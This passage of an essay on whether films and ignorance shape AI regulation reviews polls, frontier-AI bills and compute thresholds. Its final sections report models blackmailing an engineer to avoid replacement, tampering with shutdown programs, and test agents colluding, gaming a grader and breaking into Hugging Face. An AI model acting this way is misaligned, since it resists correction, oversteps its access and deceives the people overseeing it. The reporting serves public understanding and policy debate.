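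Sixty students in one city can't represent the public, and asking people to describe a very negative future practically invites them to describe a film. Still, the interviews show, as the killer-robot experiments couldn't, that a film can supply the picture in people's heads without persuading them that it will come true. The students' answers also weaken one piece of Young and Carpenter's evidence. Seven of the eight who denied any influence had mentioned science fiction themselves, which suggests that people's own explanations of their views are a poor guide to what shaped them.

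### Which worries make people act

Politicians respond more to people who write letters and vote than to people who feel vaguely uneasy. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages about AI would make Americans act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

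Messages about jobs came first, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and it ranked only fourth of six even among people aged 18 to 24, the group that liked it most. This result would be very surprising if the demand for regulation came mainly from stories about the end of the world.

The method ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show how many people any of them would persuade. Participants also didn't have to sign anything. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence could distort its average. This happened with mental health, where one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the theme's average.

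Trippenbach and colleagues aren't neutral, since they work for organisations involved in campaigning and policy, and they believe the extinction risk is real. They recommend talking about jobs and children partly because they think this will create pressure for laws against the larger danger. A critic could fairly object that voters would be asking for one thing and getting another, but that is different from claiming that a film frightened them.

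They argue that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives. All three explanations are plausible, but the test measured only which messages people preferred, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how people talk about public problems, thinks apocalyptic language can even reduce support for rules. Writing in The Contrarian in late 2026, a member of the institute argued that promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse both make AI's course sound inevitable, which makes passing a law seem pointless. The writer criticised Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wants action, for comparing the Senate to a glacier and AI's risks to a rushing stream. The writer also said that policymakers talked about the agents that attacked Hugging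 Face as if they were characters from *Terminator 2*, and thinks this leads people to consider punishing the agents instead of regulating the company that built them.

This is a useful warning to campaigners, but the article gives no sample sizes or effects, so it's hard to tell how much such language matters. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) gives some reason for doubt. It reports three experiments on dystopian stories, a genre that includes *The Hunger Games*. Jones and Paris found no evidence that the stories reduced people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it, but the stories did make people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence.

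Fiction can change political attitudes, sometimes in ways nobody expected. This supports the critics' general case against film-driven politics more than their case about AI. *The Hunger Games* is about a cruel government, and a reader who finishes it ready to defend a rebellion has learned nothing about whether software might escape its operators and doesn't necessarily want an audit requirement.

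### What people told pollsters before and after July

Large majorities wanted AI rules well before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, who rated how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. Support was strong in every country and highest in China, Britain and the United States.

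They then showed people pairs of imaginary policies for AI in workplaces, policing or war. Each policy put either safety or innovation first, relied on either governments or technology firms, and worked at either the national or the international level. People chose safety-first policies 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. The gaps on the other two choices were about a quarter as large. Americans also preferred safety to innovation and government authority to self-regulation, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. In China the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance.

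People who thought AI was risky were more likely to want it regulated, which supports the critics' view that perceived danger matters. But people who knew more about AI also wanted regulation more. This weakens the claim that the demand comes from ignorance, although a survey like this can't show that knowledge causes support. Whether people were left-wing or right-wing made no difference.

Several American polls suggest how opinion has changed. The oldest comes from a survey that Kelley, Yang and colleagues ran in eight countries in July 2019 and reported in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021). The 2023 poll used the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction.

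| Date | People asked | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 1,406 Americans who had heard of AI | AI's long-term effect on society | 21% mostly good, 17% mostly bad, 40% either, depending on what happens | Kelley and colleagues |
| July 2023 | 1,001 American voters | Whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% agreed | Kestin and Soares |
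| Late 2026, compared with 2024 | Adults aged 18 to 29 (Gallup) | Whether AI does more harm than good | 47% said more harm, up from 27% | The Contrarian |
| November 2026 | Voters in NBC's exit poll | Whether AI will do society more harm than good | Two-thirds said more harm | NDTV Profit |

Opinion has clearly turned against AI since 2019, even allowing for the different questions. Whether July's attack contributed is much less clear, because none of these pollsters asked the same people, or even similar people, the same question shortly before and shortly after it. Gallup's increase covers about two years, during which young people also had reason to worry about finding work. The exit poll followed months of argument about data centres.

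The poll on extinction also needs careful reading, because people can easily agree that something should be a priority when they don't have to give anything up for it. In a 2025 survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment among the world's problems. A voter may sincerely agree with the poll's statement and still choose a candidate because of rent.

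Real events can draw attention to AI regulation. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Americans and others hardly ever searched the internet for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, even after famous scientists had signed the extinction statement. Searches rose when newspapers reported that teenagers had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, though a search isn't a demand for a law. Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinion on AI to respond to events as opinion on nuclear power has, so the July attack may well have affected it. A poll that asked the same question in June and August could have shown whether it did.

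### A film from 1984

These studies measure short-term effects because experimenters can't undo people's past exposure to films. They can only add a headline or a reminder to what people have already seen. If *The Terminator* (1984) changed how a generation thinks about machines, that change would be present in both groups in every experiment, so comparing the groups wouldn't reveal it.

Finding people who escaped the influence is nearly impossible. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS poll in which only 19% had seen none of the AI films on a list that included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Those people presumably differ from everyone else in age and interests, and like the student in Budapest, they have still heard the jokes. In the 2019 survey, 40% of people said they had learned about AI from films or television programmes, and only 13% from using products that contained it.

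The best available evidence is the timing of the change in public opinion. In 2019, more Americans expected AI to be mostly good for society than mostly bad, but in 2026 most voters expected the opposite. The film was just as famous in both years, so its fame can't explain the change by itself. The film might still have contributed, if people who read about runaway agents in July found the story easier to believe because they had already seen something like it on screen.

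Films could also make people less worried about AI. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real dangers because they sound like science fiction, and a few of their students had grown more positive about AI because they found the films so negative. When Trump assured a cheerful audience that the robots would not be taking over, he relied on them knowing the story and finding it silly. If a film makes some voters anxious and others scornful, it could affect both groups strongly without changing the poll average.

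## Whether fiction and ignorance show in AI laws

Only a few hundred people vote on a federal law, so a film that barely changes the average voter's views could still matter if the right official saw it. Films have reached presidents, generals and senators. A film may have caused a policy, prompted someone to investigate, or merely supplied a name for a problem officials were already working on. We can separately test a film's influence by checking what the laws cover, which should include some of its plot if the film produced them.

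### Films that reached presidents

On 4 June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, describes what followed. A few days later, in a meeting about missiles, Reagan described the plot to his advisers and a group of congressmen. He asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

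Reagan might never have asked without the film, which supports the view that fiction influences policy. But Vessey gave his answer after looking at real computers. The film's writers had also consulted Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation engineer who had warned in 1967 that networked computers were insecure. His warning reached a president 16 years later, through the film. The directive dealt with spies and intruders, not with computers that start wars. Its main fault was giving the National Security Agency power over civilian computers, which Congress largely reversed in 1987.

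A House subcommittee also played a clip from the film at a hearing in September 1983, and a committee report on the first federal computer crime law, passed in 1984, called the film's portrayal of dialling into computers realistic. In the summer of 1983, however, a group of Milwaukee teenagers had broken into computers at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and at a New York cancer hospital. One of them testified at the September hearing. We can't now separate the film's effect on Congress from that of the real break-ins.

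The more famous recent case is weaker evidence of fiction's influence. Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, the film that the Fox News op-ed complained about, before he signed his executive order on AI in October 2023. Its villain, a sentient AI called the Entity, sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI", he saw plenty more to worry about in the film.

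Reed's joke assumed that Biden was already concerned about AI, and the dates support this. The White House had published a set of principles for AI in October 2022, and Biden had met the heads of AI companies in May 2023, before the film opened in July. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The film may have made Biden keener to act, since Reed said it gave him more to worry about, but it didn't start the policy. The order's sections on discrimination, privacy and labelling AI-made content weren't inspired by the Entity.

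The order made companies report on any model that took more than 10²⁶ (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations to train. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, but several of the laws below use the same number.

### Films that only supplied a phrase

In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, began to use the phrase "Terminator conundrum" for the question of whether the United States should build autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had issued its rule on such weapons more than three years earlier, in November 2012, so Selva's phrase could not have caused it. The rule requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

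Charli Carpenter, whose polls found that the label "killer robots" hardly changed people's answers, also studied the people who chose the label. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading figures in the campaign against autonomous weapons and attended its main events. Films were part of the campaign's shared culture. Campaigners used them to make jokes and get attention, but the films were also a liability for those who wanted diplomats to take them seriously. The campaign's formal argument was that if no person chose the target, it is unclear who should be held legally responsible for an unlawful killing. The campaign began in 2013 and, even with any help from the films, had not won a treaty by the end of 2025.

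At a hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, read out Sam Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have had in mind "the effect on jobs, which is really my biggest nightmare". This seems to support the critics, and people worried about extinction treated it as proof that senators couldn't understand a plain sentence. Blumenthal did read Altman poorly, although he offered his reading as a guess and then asked Altman for his own biggest nightmare. But the exchange doesn't show that films influenced him, because he turned a warning about extinction into one about unemployment.

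In July 2023 Blumenthal told another hearing that "the future is not science fiction or fantasy". He was responding to witnesses who expected severe dangers within about two years, including Dario Amodei, who had warned that AI could soon help people make biological weapons. The forecast may have been wrong, but Blumenthal got it from an expert witness rather than from the films. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley later proposed requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release.

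Of these cases, only *WarGames* clearly had an effect, which was to prompt an inquiry. Officials can also be influenced by a film without mentioning it. These cases can't rule that out, so we have to look at the laws.

### Six laws and bills

None of the six main laws and bills on frontier models regulates conscious machines or robot armies. California's SB 1047 was the first to attract wide attention. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, its sponsor returned with the milder SB 53. Counsel Stack reproduces SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk from the state's code. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models. The federal proposals are the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which their sponsors introduced on the same day in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)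 from Lori Trahan's office sets out the FRONTIER Act's penalties.

| | Who is covered | Harm or event in question | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage, from weapons, cyberattacks or crimes by a model | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down fully, yearly outside audit, incident reports within 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training computing, 30% for repeat violations | Vetoed September 2024 |
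| SB 53 (California) | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
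| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | "Systemic risk" to health, safety, security, rights or society | Testing, reducing risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Frontier Act (federal) | Over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for richer developers | As in SB 53 | Published framework, yearly audit, incident reports; licensed outside verifiers for the largest firms | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | In committee, under revision |
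| AI Kill Switch Act (federal) | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, at firms earning at least $500 million a year from them | 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, resisting shutdown, hiding from monitors, or loss of control | Ability to slow, suspend or shut down the system; incident reports within 15 days | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | In committee |

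Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of developers' safeguards, starting in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

The Frontier Act grew out of a 269-page draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split the draft into separate bills because as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it as a single bill. In September Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December, but Trahan began rewriting the bill instead. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that under her November outline,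 states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would make companies disclose work on recursive self-improvement, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Both federal bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so their supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. AP found in early December that lawmakers had not agreed on which core ideas belong in a final law.

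A Senate bill on shutdown got a little further before it was blocked. In September, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which lets any single senator block a bill. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul blocked it and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. That objection would have less force against the House bill, which exempts anyone who earns less than $500 million a year from the technology, though the bill might still cover a very large medical software company that built its product on a frontier model.

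### Real incidents, forecasts and the film

A provision can resemble *The Terminator* and also address something that has happened, so the table below separates the evidence behind each provision from its resemblance to the film.

| Provision | Where it appears | Evidence behind it | Resemblance to the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | SB 1047, SB 53 | Documented: OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it | None |
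| Security for a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | All except the Kill Switch Act | Documented: Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023 | None |
| Risk of help with biological or chemical weapons | All except the Kill Switch Act | Mostly projected | None |
| Cyberattacks a model carries out with little human oversight | SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE Act, Frontier Act | Projected when California legislated, documented since July 2026 | Slight |
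| Models that deceive developers or hide from monitors | SB 53, RAISE Act, Frontier Act, Kill Switch Act | Documented, mainly in tests | Some |
| Ability to shut a model down | SB 1047, Kill Switch Act | Projected, with some support from tests | Strong |
| Loss of control on a catastrophic scale | SB 53, RAISE Act, EU AI Act, Frontier Act | Projected | Strong |

The provisions that most resemble *The Terminator* have had the least success. SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely. Newsom vetoed it, and California left the requirement out of SB 53. The Kill Switch Act is still in committee, and Paul blocked Kennedy's version. The American laws that have passed mostly require companies to publish plans and report accidents.

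Loss of control appears in laws that passed. The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions the risk of models "making copies of themselves". Without some evidence that AI could do this, it would be fair to suspect that the drafters got the idea from fiction. The wording of the law can't settle whether such evidence exists, which is a technical question about what tests and incidents have shown.

Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence comes closest to the film. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that the bill's definition includes systems capable enough to dominate humans, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". That fairly describes what Skynet does. The bill is the strongest example for critics who see fiction in American legislation, though its sponsors would reply that they got the idea from the companies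 that say they are trying to build superintelligence.

A provision's resemblance to a film is weak evidence that the film inspired it. The Kill Switch Act may recall the failed attempt to shut down Skynet described in *Terminator 2*, but factories had emergency stop buttons long before the first film came out in 1984, and stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast. Mark Beall, who runs a lobbying group that supports the bill, compares it to brakes on a car. Many of the comparisons to the films come from journalists. In *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, Yona begins with the "Terminator" films, and the Polish technology site Tabletowo explains Skynet at length before discussing the bill.

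The sponsors cite events from 2026 instead. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Ted Lieu's office wrote that the danger was "no longer theoretical", because an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face. It also complained that the Commerce Department had needed an export law, which was poorly suited to the job, to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI policy, dates the change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do. Before that, Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the Trump administration had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security.

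The House's drafting office stamped the Kill Switch Act on 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. So the attack can't have inspired the bill, although it gave the sponsors a strong reason to introduce it. The Frontier Act's main ideas also predate the disclosure. Its June draft already included transparency rules, incident reports and independent verifiers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

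### Whether the bills fit the attack

The text of the Kill Switch Act fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* concludes that the attack wouldn't necessarily have triggered the bill's emergency powers. The bill doesn't define "structured testing", so a government lawyer could argue that a model is no longer in a structured test once it breaks into another company's computers, while a company lawyer would argue that it still is.

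California's SB 53 has a different gap. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The Frontier Act drops that condition, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under it. That is an improvement, but the Frontier Act does not define loss of control.

The Kill Switch Act defines a "loss-of-control scenario" far too broadly, as any case in which a covered system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. A chatbot that learned to flatter people because they rated flattering answers higher would arguably meet this definition, though most people would call it annoying rather than out of control. The bill does require officials' orders to be proportionate to the incident, but people shouldn't have to rely on the Department of Homeland Security's judgment to know whether flattery counts as loss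 of control.

These are real drafting errors, and they give some support to the charge that legislators lack the knowledge to regulate AI, but they don't look like the result of fear. Someone panicking about runaway AI would be unlikely to exempt laboratory tests, where new models are least predictable.

The Frontier Act shows even less sign of panic. It requires the largest developers to show outside verifiers that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A model that would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $2 billion in damage would pass easily, because the expected damage would be $20 million. People who fear extinction will object that nobody can estimate such probabilities well, and that large profits would excuse a great deal of risk. If the commerce secretary orders a company to stop using a model,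 a provisional order expires after 45 days, and the burden of justifying the order at a hearing falls on the secretary.

The Trump administration's request to Congress has even less in common with The Terminator. In a framework published in March, the White House asked Congress to protect children, limit electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to AP.

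### What Congress knows

When Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, he said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence. Kennedy rejected this because another study would mean more delay. Both senators had a point, and Congress once had an office that could have helped them.

The Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972, wrote about 750 studies for Congress on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors. A new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to save roughly $20 million a year, and cut the staff of House committees by about a third. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the same work. In a 2017 report by the Congressional Management Foundation, 81% of senior congressional staff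 said that access to good nonpartisan expertise within the legislature was very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with it.

There is little direct evidence of what legislators know about AI, but one experiment tested what gets their attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank that emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and some only described the think tank. Legislators showed about as much interest in the stories as in the expert information, and less in the plain description.

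This supports part of the case against fear-driven regulation, since a legislator who responds equally to an anecdote and to an expert might well respond to an alarming anecdote. But the experiment measured interest, such as clicking on a link, rather than votes, and the stories weren't film plots. The legislators also responded to expertise, and the critics' strongest claims would hold only if they ignored it.

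The charge of ignorance is weakest against the people who wrote the two federal bills. Obernolte entered AI contests as a teenager, studied at Caltech, earned a master's degree in AI at UCLA and then left to run a video game company. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) calls him "that rarest of birds", a legislator who understands science. It also compares the young Obernolte to the hero of *WarGames*, so fiction appears even in a profile of a legislator with his qualifications. He is not an enthusiast for regulation, and has tried for years to reconcile rules for AI with his party's dislike of interfering in business.

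Ted Lieu, who wrote the Kill Switch Act, has a computer science degree from Stanford, but understanding computers didn't stop him from worrying about AI. In January 2023 he published a *New York Times* article titled "I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out." It opened with a film-like scene of autonomous weapons roaming the streets, which Lieu then revealed ChatGPT had written.

Other members of Congress are learning about AI. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat in his seventies, has been studying for a master's degree in machine learning. He now helps lead the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members have joined. Lau and colleagues report that its members plan to investigate AI failures quickly, using contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services.

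A few well-informed members can write a bill, but hundreds of others have to vote on it, and most of them must rely on someone else to tell them what it does. Much of the available advice comes from AI companies. Rebecca Kern, a technology policy reporter, told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois, and that a federal law modelled on those would meet less resistance from the industry. Legislators who can't judge a technical claim may adopt a company's wording, which seems a more realistic danger than their mistaking *The Terminator* for fact.

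States can get independent advice if they want it. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for a report on frontier AI, and they recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. SB 53 includes all three. A legislature that knows its limits ought to act on expert advice in this way, although in California it took a veto and another year.

### Counting operations as a test of competence

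Compute thresholds are the best place to look for technical ignorance, because they express a judgement about danger as a number. All six texts use a measure of computing, and four use 10²⁶ operations. If that number is unreasonable, the charge of ignorance has some force.

Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a language model by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) it uses for each piece of text, and then by the number of pieces of text it trains on. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). That is about one-thirtieth of the American laws' threshold for a frontier model, and it is also below the EU's lower threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported results close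 to those of the best American models of late 2024.

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. The estimate is uncertain, and progress could be faster. The table shows how much computing it would take to match a model that initially needed 10²⁶ operations if efficiency improved by a factor of 3 or 6 each year. The costs assume a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for a constant $2 an hour.

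| Years later | Operations needed at 3× a year | Cost | Operations needed at 6× a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $139 million | 10²⁶ | $139 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $46 million | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $23 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $15 million | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $5.1 million | 4.6 × 10²³ | $640,000 |

If a model trained with 10²⁶ operations is dangerous enough to regulate today, in three years a company could build an equally dangerous one for about $5 million, and perhaps much less. Under these thresholds, the company wouldn't have to tell California, New York or the federal government anything.

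Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led research at the AI company Cohere, makes the general case against such rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changing, so thresholds will probably miss the dangers they are meant to catch. Better data can make a small model more capable than a large one. A developer can also improve a finished model's results by letting it work longer on each problem, but training thresholds don't count that extra computing. A swarm of agents is more dangerous than one agent, but running a thousand copies of a model doesn't increase the amount of computing used to train it.

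Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold but requires much less of companies that cross it.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter, but don't think they should decide by themselves which models are dangerous. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and no government could test them all. A threshold reduces these to a few dozen, and officials or auditors then examine what those models can do. Compute is useful for this because a developer knows roughly how many operations it will use before training starts, an official can check the figure against bills for chips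 and electricity, and the largest models tend to be the most capable.

Similarly, a tax office might audit everyone who reports an income above $10 million, knowing that some of them are honest and that many cheats earn less. That would be a reasonable use of a small staff. It would become a bad policy only if the office concluded that everyone below $10 million was honest, or never updated the figure as circumstances changed.

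The threshold is hard to change because no single number can serve two reasonable aims. A government that wants to watch for new abilities should raise it as models grow. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used for the largest models grew about four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, the largest models would use 64 times as much after three years, and a fixed threshold would catch many models that were by then far behind the frontier. A government that wants to find every model with a particular dangerous ability should instead lower the threshold, but it would soon be regulating small start-ups and university laboratories.

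The EU handles this fairly well because the European Commission may change its threshold for systemic risk, designate a model below it as a systemic risk, or accept a developer's argument that a model above it isn't one. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

The Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars instead of operations. At the prices assumed above, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. If rental prices halved, it would buy twice as many, so a developer could train a larger model without reaching the threshold. Better methods would also make a model trained with the same number of operations more capable. But the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definition every year and consider what the systems can do, so it could adjust for these changes.

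The Frontier Act has the strangest rule. A new Commerce Department official would have to review the compute threshold at least every two years and set it at the level that best captures the models that pose a catastrophic risk, but could only raise it. The official would also have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", even though better algorithms are the main reason to lower a threshold. If a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations turned out in 2029 to be as dangerous as today's largest, the official would be legally required to cover it but unable to lower the threshold to do so.

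Ignorance doesn't explain this well, because the drafters obviously knew about efficiency and one of the sponsors has a graduate degree in AI. It looks more like a political bargain, in which small companies get a guarantee that the law will never expand to cover them. That is a respectable aim, and the bill's revenue tests already partly achieve it. Trahan could fix the problem in her revision by replacing "increase" with "change".

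## What tests and incidents show about catastrophic risk

Several frontier AI laws mention loss of control, and whether they should depends on how AI systems behave. Researchers can stage tests, study unplanned incidents, and measure what models can do on request, but all of this evidence has weaknesses. A model may behave differently in a staged test than in use. Incidents are real, but it can be hard to work out what caused them. Measuring a model's hacking skill shows what it could do for a criminal, but not whether any criminal will manage to use it.

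### Blackmail and shutdown tests

In spring 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of an invented company. The emails revealed that the company was about to replace the model, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs the model threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

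Critics replied that Anthropic's test had steered the model toward blackmail. The inbox contained little besides a threat and a secret, and the researchers had deliberately closed off gentler options. Models also learn from human writing, including many stories about machines that fight for their lives, so a model might simply be imitating those stories.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects several criticisms of research on scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. According to these criticisms, some experiments encourage a model to play an evil AI, others show what a model can do when pushed rather than what it tends to do, and none can show how often scheming would happen in ordinary use. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared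 this research to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes.

One of Anthropic's results counts against the idea that Claude Opus 4 was only acting when it blackmailed the engineer. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. This is also a problem for testers, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will pass tests even if it would behave badly in real use. Anthropic has since reported that newer Claude models almost never resort to blackmail in this scenario, which may be because they behave better or because they recognise a well-known test.

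Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, ran the best-known shutdown tests, also in 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 model tampered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still tampered with the program in 7 of 100 runs.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused by conflicting orders to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they told the models that the shutdown took priority, the tampering stopped. Palisade then tested more models with explicit orders not to interfere, and some interfered anyway, in one case 97% of the time.

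A model doesn't have to fear death to behave this way. Like Russell's coffee robot, a model that has learned to finish tasks may treat a shutdown as one more obstacle. Confusion over instructions is another possible explanation, and a less sinister one than self-preservation, but an off switch that works only when the operator words the order perfectly is unreliable.

### The attack on Hugging Face

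The most serious incident so far was unscripted. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running a hacking test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and was told clearly that other methods would not count. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into this way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some, mostly those with impossible tasks, found a way to exchange messages.

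Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

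The agents' motive for breaking into Hugging Face was petty. They mainly wanted to find out how the automated marker for their tests worked. Within hours they had figured out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the marker to read through their work and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. The marker didn't in fact check for cheating in the way they expected.

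Their cooperation was more impressive. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and agents developed conventions for claiming work and vetoing one another's plans. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing, because the results might help the rest. This may be partly because OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some circumstances, but the investigators did not look into it.

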